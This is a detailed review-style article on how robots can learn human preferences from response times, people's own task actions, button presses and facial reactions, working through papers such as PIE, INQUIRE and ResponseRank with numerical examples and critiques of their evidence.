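Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built a learning method on this equation, which gives the strength of a preference up to a constant that represents the person's caution.

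The first formula is the choice model from inverse reinforcement learning, with the rationality coefficient β equal to 2a. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. Suppose one person has a caution of 1 and values the left motion 1 unit more than the right, while another has a caution of 2 and values it only half a unit more. Both pick the left motion 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second 3.05.

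Dividing choice by time gives 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. This exaggerates the gap between them because the ratio also depends on each person's caution. The exaggeration matters when a robot compares people with each other, but not when it only ranks options for one person, because that person's caution scales every option's ratio by the same constant.

### Ten out of ten, twice

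Suppose a person compares two new motions, A and B, with the robot's usual one, ten times each. They pick the new motion every time, taking an average of 0.8 seconds for A and 2.5 seconds for B. The average choice is 1 in both cases, so the strengths are 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for A and 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 for B.

Choices alone can't separate A from B. Taken literally, the choice formula makes both preferences infinitely strong, because only an infinite difference in value would guarantee a perfect record. A common fix is to count ten out of ten as 9.5, which keeps the estimates finite but still gives A and B the same score.

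Suppose the doorbell rings during one of the answers about A, and that answer takes 20 seconds. The average for A rises to 2.72 seconds and its strength falls from 1.25 to about 0.37, slightly below B's, so a single interruption reverses the ranking.

Researchers usually remove such outliers before fitting a model. For one of their datasets, Li and colleagues dropped answers that took less than 0.2 seconds or lay more than five standard deviations above the mean. That rule would never remove a slow answer from the ten about A, because none of ten values can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above their mean. It can work on a longer record, such as the roughly 170 answers each person gave in that dataset, but a robot doesn't have that many answers from a new user.

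### Strong preferences gain the most

The formulas also show when response times are worth measuring. The table assumes a caution of 1. Its last column, derived from Li and colleagues' error formulas, compares the two methods when a robot repeats one question many times.

| Difference in value | Picks the better option | Average decision time | Untimed answers worth one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
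| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s | 186 |

Response times add little when preferences are weak, because people change their minds often enough for their choices to show how strong the preference is. When preferences are strong, people nearly always make the same choice, but they decide faster as the preference grows. Increasing the difference from 2 to 4 changes only about two choices in 100 but roughly halves the decision time.

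Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten options and 50 questions. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and did no harm when preferences were weak. The method that used only choices got worse once preferences became very strong, because the simulated person gave almost the same answers whether their preference was strong or extreme.

The robot can avoid this problem without timing answers by asking only about options the person values almost equally. But it doesn't know in advance which options those are, and questions about them take longer to answer. If teaching effort is measured by the person's time, four easy questions can take as much effort as one hard one.

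### Simulated people with real habits

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a task in which a program must find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. The program describes each option by a list of features and assumes that the option's value is a weighted sum of those features. For each question, it divides the average choice by the average decision time. It then fits the weights to these ratios with ordinary linear regression, so an answer about one pair of options also helps estimate the values of others. After each round of questions, it drops the options with the lowest estimated values, until one remains.

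The tests used three existing datasets. In the first, 42 people each made 60 to 200 choices between gambles that gave an equal chance of two foods. In the second, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack. In the third, 39 people each made 49 to 100 choices between two snacks.

Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices and response times, then had the fitted models answer the program's questions in place of the people. They ran each method 300 times for every simulated person and time budget. On all three datasets, the program picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone. The version that concentrated on close questions did worse than both. Li and colleagues plot the error rates without giving a single figure for the gain.

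Forgetting to subtract the non-decision time made almost no difference. In the example with A and B, an extra 0.75 seconds on every answer would lower the strengths from 1.25 to 0.65 and from 0.4 to 0.31, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

The simulated people were never distracted, and their response times fit the drift-diffusion model exactly, because the model generated them. These tests are good evidence of how useful response times are if the model is right and people are about as cautious as these 112 were, but they can't show that the model is right for a person teaching a robot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable response times, which may be hard to get from online workers whose attention wanders, and they suggest using eye tracking to filter out careless answers.

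The method also works best when the robot repeats its questions, though people won't want to compare the same two motions ten times. The robot has to average the response times before dividing, because the average of the separate ratios is too high. For example, two identical choices that take 0.5 and 1.5 seconds have an average time of 1 second, which gives a strength of 1. Averaging their separate ratios, 2 and 0.67, would give 1.33.

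### Making errors in the time model matter less

If every question appears only once, the learner can train a model to predict the average decision time for each pair of options from their features. The predictions will contain errors, which the simplest approach passes directly into the learned reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces a training objective that largely cancels their effect.

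The simple objective looks for strengths that minimise

(choice − strength × predicted time)²

If the time model predicts 1 second for motion A, whose true average is 0.8, the estimated strength is 1 instead of 1.25. An error of 0.2 seconds has made the strength 20% too low. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction:

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × rough strength − strength × predicted time)²

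The rough strength is a first estimate, for example from choices alone. Suppose it is 1.125, 10% below the true value of 1.25. On average, the actual time is 0.2 seconds shorter than predicted, so the correction adds 0.2 × 1.125 = 0.225 to the choice. The new estimate is 1.225 / 1 = 1.225, which is 2% below the true value.

The new error is the product of the two old ones, so errors of 10% and 20% produce an error of 2%. If either the rough strength or the time model is exactly right, the error disappears. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in a supporting estimate have almost no effect on the quantity of interest.

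Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. The table above shows the same effect on a small scale. Their method doesn't need to control which questions people answer, so it could use choices a robot had already collected.

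The correction protects against a poor estimate of the average time, but it assumes that the average time measures preference strength. If people answer slowly because a question is confusing, even a perfect time model will make the preference look weaker than it is.

Very long response times can also cause problems for the proofs, so Sawarni and colleagues cap how much any single time can contribute. A cap of 5 seconds would raise A's strength after the doorbell from 0.37 to 0.82. But it would also shorten the recorded time when someone deliberates for longer than that, which makes weak preferences look stronger than they are. A higher cap reduces this bias but includes more of the time added by each interruption.

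All the response times in their experiments were simulated. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images that AI systems generated from text. An existing scoring model stood in for the person, and a drift-diffusion process turned its scores into choices and times. Training with the corrected objective recovered the scores more accurately than training with the simple objective or on choices alone.

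### Keeping only the order

Decision times also vary widely between people. In the gamble dataset, the fitted caution, a, ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. The model's average decision time for two equally good options is a², so the least cautious person would take about half a second over such a choice and the most cautious about six seconds. A robot that pooled their answers might misread the most cautious person's slow responses as indifference between the options.

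*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only the order of response times within comparable groups, such as one annotator's answers. If someone answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the method treats the first preference as stronger, without assuming how much stronger. It also adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of 0 to the bottom of every ranking, so that training pushes each chosen option above the rejected one.

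A ranking model called Plackett–Luce turns this into a probability. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each step an item's chance of coming next is

exp(its strength) / sum of exp(strength) over the items left

If the reward model gives the fast answer a strength of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, the observed order has a probability of 42%. If the strengths are swapped, the probability drops to 17%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed orders more likely. An answer without a usable time can stay in the data as a group of one, because the formula then reduces to the ordinary choice model.

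An interruption has a limited effect here. The 20-second answer moves to the bottom of its group, where it would also rank at 3 seconds if all the other answers were faster. However, the method also ignores how much faster one answer was than another, even when that difference is real.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 50 comparisons for training and large random differences in speed between five groups. It matched learning from choices alone with 61 to 83% of the data, depending on how they generated the answers. The gain was smallest when the answers came from a drift-diffusion model, where accuracy on new comparisons rose from 76.3 to 77.7%. With speed differences this large, ranking all the response times together, without groups, lowered accuracy to 69.9%, which was worse than learning from choices alone.

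They also tried real times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared answers from language models. They ranked times only within answers from the same worker about texts of similar length, in groups of at most two. On RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, the results were:

| Source of preference strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices alone) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
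| Random rankings | 47.7 |
| Worker's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four workers | 55.6 |

Rankings based on response time did no better than random rankings, and both did worse than using choices alone. On held-out comparisons from MultiPref itself, however, the time-based rankings beat choices alone, with 72.4% accuracy against 70.9%. Random rankings reached 72.2%, so the gain probably came from the ranking method's tendency to reduce overfitting rather than from the times. Choices alone reached 74.2% when training stopped one pass earlier.

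Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were a poor measure of preference strength because they included the time MultiPref's workers spent rating several qualities and justifying their choices. The good result for agreement between workers suggests that the ranking method works when the strengths are informative, but measuring agreement takes more work because four people have to answer every question.

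### Fewer questions for a new person

The most encouraging result with real response times comes from Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. It can adapt to a new person without retraining, which would suit a robot that meets new users.

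They tested it on the gamble dataset, treating a small group of the 42 participants as a new type of person and training on the rest. The table gives the accuracy for the new group.

| Example choices from the new group | Choices alone | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Eight timed choices gave better predictions than 16 untimed ones. This is fairly direct evidence that using response times can reduce teaching effort. But the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, on a scale from −10 to 10, so people had done a good deal of explicit teaching before the first choice. The new group was also small, and a different split of the participants might give a different gain.

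In simulations, response times helped with new types of people but hurt slightly with familiar ones. The accuracy of a version based on the language model GPT-2 rose from 69.4 to 87.5% on a type of person absent from its training, but fell from 92.5 to 90.5% on familiar types. In the real data, however, accuracy on familiar types with 16 examples rose from 67.5 to 71.0%.

Sun and colleagues also prove that their method can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. They present this as a basic limit of choice data, but the proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer limited to applying a fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. Given enough varied questions, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from choices alone, up to a constant. Response times make the problem easier for this kind of network and reduce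 the number of examples it needs, but they aren't necessary.

### Real clocks and missing robots

None of these four papers tested response times with a physical robot, and only two of their experiments involved learning directly from human response times.

| Experiment | Choices | Response times | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, foods and snacks | Simulated from models of 112 people | Simulated from the same models | None |
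| Sawarni and colleagues, all tests | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial data | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Real | Real | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, control tasks | Simulated | None | Simulated bodies and a driving task |
| Sun and colleagues, artificial data | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Sun and colleagues, gambles | Real | Real | None |

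The control tasks, in which simulated bodies run, walk or swim, come closest to robotics. But in these tasks the ranking method received the true difference in score between two attempts instead of a response time, and even then its improvements were often within the margin of error.

The two experiments with real response times gave conflicting results, plausibly because their tasks differed. Choosing between two pairs of foods takes a few seconds and ends with one answer, so most of the recorded time goes into the decision. A robot that uses response times should probably ask questions like this and record when the person makes the choice, before any follow-up questions.

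Choices between robot motions are harder to time than choices between foods because motions take time to watch. If the buttons become active only when the second motion ends, someone who decided halfway through will answer at the same moment as someone who decided near the end. If the clock starts with the first motion, preferences between long motions will seem weak. Grouping questions by the length of the motions, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with texts, would help with the second problem but not the first.

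Physical disability adds another delay. If someone needs 3 extra seconds to reach the button, the strengths for A and B become 0.26 and 0.18, so A looks about 1.5 times as strong as B instead of three times. The robot could subtract the delay if it were constant, but fatigue or tremor can make it vary. Li and colleagues warn that systems based on response times could be biased against slower people, and a household robot that added up everyone's preferences would have this problem.

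Response time may be hardest to interpret when the teacher is busy. In the virtual workshop where people rated a robot while they sorted crates, a late answer could have meant only that the person was occupied with the crates. A robot that took slow answers as a sign of weaker feedback would therefore give less weight to what people said when they were busiest. It could compare response times only between answers given during the same kind of work, but then it would also need to recognise what the person was doing.

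## Button presses and the person's own actions in one estimate

In the pizza example, the robot hands over the cheese too early, and the person rolls their eyes and sets the cheese aside. PIE, a system that Candon and colleagues presented in 2026, would miss the eye roll but learn from the person setting the cheese aside. Its implicit cues are the person's own actions in the task, such as adding an ingredient or putting it back. Its explicit feedback comes from two buttons, one for acceptable robot behaviour and one for unacceptable.

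In PIE, a person's actions are evidence in themselves, whereas a response time only changes how much an answer counts. The robot can therefore learn something even from a person who never presses a button. The actions take no extra effort, since the person has to make the pizza anyway. Candon told AIhub that robot-learning research usually gives the person only one job, teaching.

Candon left faces and gestures for a later step. In the 2025 abstract with the pizza example, Candon planned to start that step by checking whether faces or gestures better predict when someone will give feedback. Candon's 2026 dissertation, which describes PIE again, still lists gestures as a cue for future work.

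### One set of weights for two cooks

The robot fetches ingredients and the person assembles the pizza, so the robot can't learn its job by copying. PIE connects the two roles by assuming that the preferences behind the person's own actions also describe what they want from the robot. Each has a reward of the form

reward = goal reward + c × (w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …)

The goal reward comes from the recipe, which the robot knows, and c sets how much preferences matter compared with the recipe. The features describe what an action does to the pizza or the table. Six cover the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two cover how many ingredients may be on the shared workspace at once. The robot has to learn the eight weights, which are the same for both cooks. If the person adds cheese while the sauce is also within reach, the weight for cheese before sauce rises, and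 the robot expects more reward for fetching the cheese first.

PIE sorts the possible actions into accepted and rejected ones after each signal:

| Signal | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts | That action | Everything else the person could have done |
| "Good" press | The robot's action | Everything else the robot could have done |
| "Bad" press | Everything else the robot could have done | The robot's action |

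*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) introduced the idea of treating all feedback as a choice between options. In that paper, a "bad" press counts as a choice of whatever the person had expected the robot to do, whereas in PIE it can be a choice of any alternative. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of deliberate feedback in the same form, including ratings, comparisons and corrections.

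### INQUIRE, the algorithm underneath

PIE takes its accepted and rejected sets from *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm for robots that ask questions. The robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two motions, or a verdict of good or bad on one motion. It estimates how much each possible question would narrow down the weights and asks the most informative one.

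The robot can also account for the person's effort by dividing the information it expects from a question by the logarithm of the question's effort score. Fitzgerald and colleagues set this score at 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a good-or-bad verdict, so the robot prefers the verdict if it expects more than about 54% as much information from it as from the demonstration. When the scores were equal, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for choices between motions. Averaged over four simulated problems, it learned better than robots that asked only one kind of question or followed a fixed order.

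The teachers were programs that gave the best available answer, and all four kinds of feedback shared a single rationality coefficient, β = 20. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest separate coefficients for future work, because a clumsy demonstration may still be good enough, while a mistaken verdict can mean the opposite of what the teacher intended. PIE uses separate coefficients and adds the person's actions. Instead of asking questions, it lets people press the buttons whenever they like.

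### Multiplying the evidence

For each signal, PIE calculates how probable the accepted actions are under a given set of weights:

probability = sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted actions / sum of exp(β × reward) over all actions

The formula uses the robot's actions and rewards with the coefficient β_exp for a button press, and the person's actions and rewards with β_imp for the person's own action. PIE multiplies the probabilities of all the signals so far and searches for the weights that maximize the product. It starts from a set of random guesses, adjusts each one in small steps and takes the average.

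Suppose the only open question is whether cheese goes on before sauce. A single weight, w, is positive if cheese goes first and negative if sauce does. Each signal concerns two options that are equally good for the recipe and whose preference rewards differ by w. The person adds the cheese first, which favours w > 0. But when the robot fetched the cheese first, they pressed "bad", which favours w < 0.

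Each signal pushes w towards the side it favours with a force of

β × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of that signal under the current estimate. A surprising signal therefore pushes hard and an expected one hardly at all. The estimate settles where the pushes balance:

| Actions for w > 0 | Presses for w < 0 | β_imp | β_exp | Estimate of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −0.28 |
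| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the two signals push equally hard in opposite directions at w = 0, so the estimate stays there. In the second row, the press starts with ten times the force of the action, so w falls until the forces balance at −0.28. At that point the press has a probability of 94% and the action 43%, and each pushes with a force of about 0.57. The estimate stays small because, with a coefficient of 10, even a weak preference would nearly always produce that press. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimated reward would still fetch the sauce first.

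In the third row, ten actions easily outweigh a press with the same coefficient. The last row is a tie because, at w = 0, ten actions with a coefficient of 1 exactly balance one press with a coefficient of 10. An eleventh action would make the estimate slightly positive. In this example, the sign of w depends only on whether the number of actions times β_imp exceeds the number of presses times β_exp, so enough actions can outweigh a press however large its coefficient is.

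Evidence from the person's actions can accumulate quickly. The person chooses the order of two toppings once per pizza, but a preference about how crowded the table is can affect nearly everything they do. Button presses are rarer because people are busy with the task. Multiplying the likelihoods also counts ten repetitions of one habit as ten independent pieces of evidence.

If all the signals favour the same side, the best estimate is infinite, as it was for ten identical choices between two motions. In practice, its size depends on when the search stops or on a limit the designer adds.

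### Returned cheese and polite presses

The goal reward helps PIE avoid inferring too much from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the cheese arrives early and the person can either add it or put it back. Adding it is worth 2 more in goal reward, and the coefficient is 1. Without any preference, the model gives adding the cheese a probability of 88%. If the person adds it, the estimate changes little, because the recipe already made that action likely. Putting the cheese back had a probability of only 12%, so it changes the estimate more than seven times as much.

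The person in the original example would therefore give strong evidence by returning the cheese, even without pressing "bad". But the model also assumes that people consider only each action's immediate reward. If someone returns the cheese to make room for a cutting board, PIE may infer that they dislike having the cheese early. Candon and colleagues acknowledge that for tasks in which rewards are rare, their formula would need to include future rewards.

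Treating a press as a choice between actions can give "good" and "bad" unequal influence on the estimate. Suppose the robot could fetch any of five ingredients and only the cheese has the feature with weight w. When w is 0, a "good" press after the robot fetches the cheese has a probability of 20%, because it amounts to choosing one action out of five. A "bad" press has a probability of 80%, because it amounts to choosing any of the other four. The "good" press therefore raises the estimate of w four times as strongly as the "bad" press lowers it.

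If the person presses "good" once and "bad" once for the same delivery, the presses don't cancel out. With a coefficient of 1, the best estimate is 1.39, a clear preference for the cheese. This is because a "good" press counts in the formula as evidence that cheese was better than all four alternatives, though the person may only have meant that it was fine. This could be a problem in practice, because the Space Invaders players mostly pressed "good job", and some people may press it just to be encouraging.

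### Ten simulated pizzas

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE in 100 simulated interactions of ten pizzas each. Each simulated person had randomly chosen preferences and chose actions with some randomness, set by a coefficient of 0.1, 1 or 10. The robot used the correct coefficient for the person's actions and the same number for the button presses.

The error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, so 0 is perfect. Averaged over the three coefficients, the final error was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with presses alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The combination was significantly better than either alone, which is good evidence that the two signals can complement each other when the model's assumptions hold.

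But the averages make presses look worse than they were, because they include the result at the lowest coefficient. The simulated person pressed a button at every step and was always right, yet at that coefficient the robot treated the presses as almost random and ended with an error of 0.44, the worst in the experiment. The averages imply that presses alone had an error of about 0.16 at the two higher coefficients. Combining presses with actions gave errors of 0.08 and 0.09 there, so adding actions still cut the error by nearly half.

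These conditions favored button presses. In the dissertation, Candon calls it unrealistic to assume that people give feedback constantly during continuous tasks and says the field lacks a good model of when they choose to give it. If the simulated person had pressed only occasionally, using presses alone would probably have worked less well, and adding the person's actions might have helped more.

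### When the robot trusts the wrong signal

Candon and colleagues then tested the effect of giving the robot wrong coefficients. The simulated person's actions had a true coefficient of 1 or 10, and the robot assumed either the right value or the other one. A wrong value for the actions significantly increased the final error, mostly when the person was fairly erratic and the robot assumed they were consistent. The assumption about presses mattered less. The simulated presses were perfect, and the error was 0.10 when the robot gave them a coefficient of 10 and 0.12 when it gave them 1. The error was highest when both coefficients were wrong.

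Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why it is dangerous for a robot to trust a person's choices too much. Suppose adding cheese first is worth 1 more to someone than adding sauce first, but they grab the sauce by mistake. With β = 1, the robot's model gives a person with that preference a 27% chance of making this slip. With β = 10, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the robot will treat almost any other explanation as more likely, including that the person prefers sauce first.

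Too little trust is usually less harmful than too much. If a person never makes mistakes, no other reward explains their choices better than their true one, whatever the value of β. A low β mainly leaves the robot less certain than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to guess low when they don't have a good estimate.

The error of 0.44 in the PIE simulation came from too little trust in perfect presses, but it does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the two studies measured different things. Ghosal and colleagues mainly measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, while the 0.44 is a distance between weights. Weights can be far from the true values and still lead to the right actions. PIE's search also takes smaller steps when β is low, so some estimates may not have moved far from their random starting points.

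### Calibrating trust

The obvious remedy is to measure how reliable each kind of feedback is. Ghosal and colleagues did this by assigning people reward functions and recording how well their feedback matched them. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a simple grid world. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. They fitted a coefficient for each kind of feedback on four of the reward functions and tested the coefficients on the fifth.

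Fitted coefficients led to better learning from demonstrations than the default of 1. They made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for, because it could ask for more comparisons once it had learned that the demonstrations were unreliable. The result comes from only seven people, but it supports PIE's use of separate coefficients.

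In their study with real people, Candon and colleagues fitted both coefficients for each person on one simple practice pizza, which provides very little data. Suppose someone makes ten choices between two options whose rewards differ by 1. Eight correct choices give a β of 1.4, nine give 2.2, and ten give an infinite value. A careful person who happened to make no mistakes on the practice pizza would therefore get far too high a coefficient unless the researchers capped it. The estimate for presses could be even less reliable, because people may press only once or twice during one pizza.

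A coefficient also can't correct for systematic bias in people's behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with such biases, including thinking only a few steps ahead and being too optimistic. When the robot assumed that their mistakes were random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one, and the robot concludes that the small reward must be almost as valuable as the larger one.

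Modelling the right kind of bias was often enough for the robot to do much better, even when it assumed the wrong degree of bias. For PIE, this would mean modelling people's habit of pressing "good" to encourage the robot. Lowering β_exp would make those presses count less, but they would still shift the estimate in the same direction.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational ones, if the robot models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under four different reward functions, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two. Likewise, if everyone who makes pizza puts the sauce on first, whatever their preferences, a robot that watches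 someone do it a hundred times won't learn what that person likes.

### Twenty-one people and three pizzas

In the laboratory study, 21 people, 16 of them students, each made three pizzas with a robot arm. Shutter, a small robot on the table, looked at and spoke to them, and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. It gave these reminders only before the arm picked something up, the timing that had prompted more presses in the Space Invaders study. Participants chose a preference from a list and talked through some scenarios to show that they understood it. This gave the researchers a known preference to compare the estimates with.

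They then analysed the same sessions in three ways. To measure the practical effect of the errors, they simulated a robot that acted on each estimate and counted how often its action differed from the best one for that person.

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Wrong robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Presses alone | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions alone | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The combination had the lowest error in the weights, but the overall difference between the three methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Button presses alone were significantly worse than the average of the three (p = 0.037). The researchers didn't compare the methods in pairs and advise interpreting the results cautiously.

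The robot took a slightly smaller share of wrong actions when it learned from the person's actions alone than when it also used button presses. The 3-point gap is well within the noise, since the standard errors are about 6 or 7 points. Still, there was no sign in the study that adding presses improved the robot's behaviour. Candon and colleagues describe the real-world results as showing a similar trend to the simulation, which is true of the weights but not of the robot's actions.

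The two measures can disagree because the robot's choice may depend only on whether a weight is positive or negative. If the true weight for adding cheese first is 0.1, an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.8 but gives the right order, while an estimate of −0.1 is off by only 0.2 but gives the wrong order. The share of wrong actions is more useful to the person making the pizza.

Task actions look promising as a cue because they led to fewer wrong robot actions than presses did and required nothing extra from the person. But even the best method got about a third of the robot's actions wrong after three pizzas, and the errors in the weights were several times larger than in the simulation. Some of that gap is because the simulated people made ten pizzas instead of three. The simulated presses were also perfect and constant, and the simulated people chose their actions exactly as the model assumed.

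### A robot that hadn't learned yet

Candon and colleagues ran the learning after the sessions. While people made their pizzas, the robot followed the recipe and didn't use their feedback. The study therefore can't show whether people would have noticed an improvement or pressed the buttons less often as the robot learned. All three analyses also used the same sessions, so none of them required less teaching than the others.

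The lack of adaptation may also have changed the feedback people gave. Someone who presses "bad" and sees the robot make the same mistake on the next pizza has little reason to press it again. A robot that adapted might receive more presses at first, but fewer later as it made fewer mistakes. It would also learn less from people's actions once it always brought the right ingredient, because they would no longer have to put anything back.

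The assumption that human and robot share the same preferences was also safe in these experiments, because it was built into the simulation and the real participants chose from preferences that the researchers had defined for the whole team. At home, a cook might leave four open containers on the table but want the robot to bring one at a time. PIE would learn from the open containers that the cook likes a crowded table, and would bring everything at once. The cook could object with the "bad" button, but would have to press it often enough to outweigh the evidence from their own actions.

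PIE also requires specifying in advance which features might matter. If someone cares about how fast the arm moves, and speed isn't one of the eight features, the robot can only treat their reactions as evidence of preferences about order or space. PIE gives all of one person's button presses the same coefficient, so a press after a long hesitation counts as much as an immediate one. Candon suggests that future versions could include how confident the robot is in each signal.

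## When reactions and explicit feedback disagree

PIE settles a conflict between button presses and the person's own actions by adding up the evidence on each side. This works only if the robot has a roughly accurate estimate of how reliable each signal is at that moment. When someone scowls while pressing "good job", the camera may have misread their expression, they may be annoyed about something else, or they may have pressed the button just to be polite. The robot should respond differently in each case.

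### How often faces match presses

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* has the largest dataset. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. For up to 15 minutes, they pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it while a camera filmed their faces. The agent learned only from the key presses. The researchers excluded 63 people, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions, pressing the keys at random or interrupting their relatives. A neural network then learned to predict whether each key press was a reward or a punishment from the two seconds of video around it.

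The roughly 207,000 presses were split almost evenly between the two keys, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the network's accuracy on people who were not in its training data.

| Condition | Positive presses | Negative presses | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would also count | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Saw a leaderboard of their family or friends | 75% | 70% | 73% |
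| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Telling people to make a facial expression that matched each press raised accuracy by 4 points, and showing them a leaderboard raised it by 7. The 70% and 78% accuracies came from people given that instruction, so they partly reflect posed expressions. The other two figures are better guides to spontaneous reactions.

The network's accuracy measures how well a face predicts the press, so these results don't mean that faces contradict presses a third of the time. The network made some of its errors on faces that matched the press or showed no expression. It also learned what faces mean from the presses themselves. If people grin when Mario falls into a pit and then press the punishment key, the network learns that this grin goes with punishment, and the pair counts as a correct prediction. Measuring the true rate of disagreement would require interpreting the faces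 independently of the presses.

The researchers also retrained the agent on recorded games, using the predicted signs in place of the real ones. With the less accurate predictions from the first three groups, it did slightly better than with random signs. With the last group's predictions, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 with the real signs. A face decoder that is right 70% of the time is therefore a poor substitute for the keys, though it might be useful alongside them.

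Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, compared reactions with explicit verdicts more directly. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. After each attempt, the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, and the person answered "affirmative" or "negative". The robot made at least one mistake on purpose. Two observers, rather than a decoder, counted the nonverbal reactions in the videos. The participants didn't know that their reactions were being studied.

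Reactions mostly matched the verdicts. Frowns were about two and a half times as common when the robot got a limb wrong as when it got one right, and head shakes occurred almost only during mistakes. But smiles and nods were also about twice as common during mistakes (for smiles, 0.15 per limb compared with 0.07). Hayes and colleagues suggest that smiles and nods commonly accompany correct demonstrations, but their counts don't support this.

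With so few people, one expressive person can change these averages a lot. The most expressive participant produced about 78 reactions, while the average was 32. Three others barely reacted even to mistakes they had noticed, so a robot can't take a blank face as approval.

### A face may be about something else

Some apparent conflicts arise because the person is reacting to something other than the robot. In one clip from the online Space Invaders study that Candon described to AIhub, a player looks confused and upset. A robot that saw only the player's face might conclude that its last move was a mistake, but the game record shows that the player had just lost a life for the first time. This single example doesn't show how common such reactions are.

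In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial expressions add anything to what people say. Each of the 194 participants played two games with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner came over to help early, and in the other it helped only after clearing its own side of the screen. The researchers then tried to predict which partner each person preferred. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 when every prediction is right.

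The best model scored 0.50 with survey answers alone, 0.56 with facial and head movements added, and 0.60 with a summary of the game as well. Naive guessing scored at most 0.33. Adding nonverbal reactions improved three of the four types of model and made one worse. The gain is encouraging but may be partly luck, because Candon and colleagues reported the best result from each set of inputs and had more chances of a high score when they included the reactions. By their description, there were four ways to prepare the survey answers but up to 80 ways to combine them with the reactions.

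It is also unclear whether the game record helped the model interpret faces. The record contained totals for each game, such as lives left and enemies destroyed, but not what happened just before each expression. Those totals may have predicted people's preferences directly. The comparison didn't include a model that used survey answers and game data without faces, which could have settled this.

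Even when people are reacting to the robot, the same expression can mean different things. Candon and Vázquez (2022), in *Context2*, give the example of a robot that helps someone cook. A smile just after it hands over a spoon may mean thanks. If the robot has only been watching, the smile may mean the person feels awkward.

People may also judge several qualities at once. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 people posed for a robot photographer that moved its camera, told jokes and sometimes deliberately turned away. They then watched the video and rated every action from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. Someone could laugh at a joke and still think the robot was a poor photographer. If they were using a button to rate its photography, the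 laugh and a "bad" press would both be accurate.

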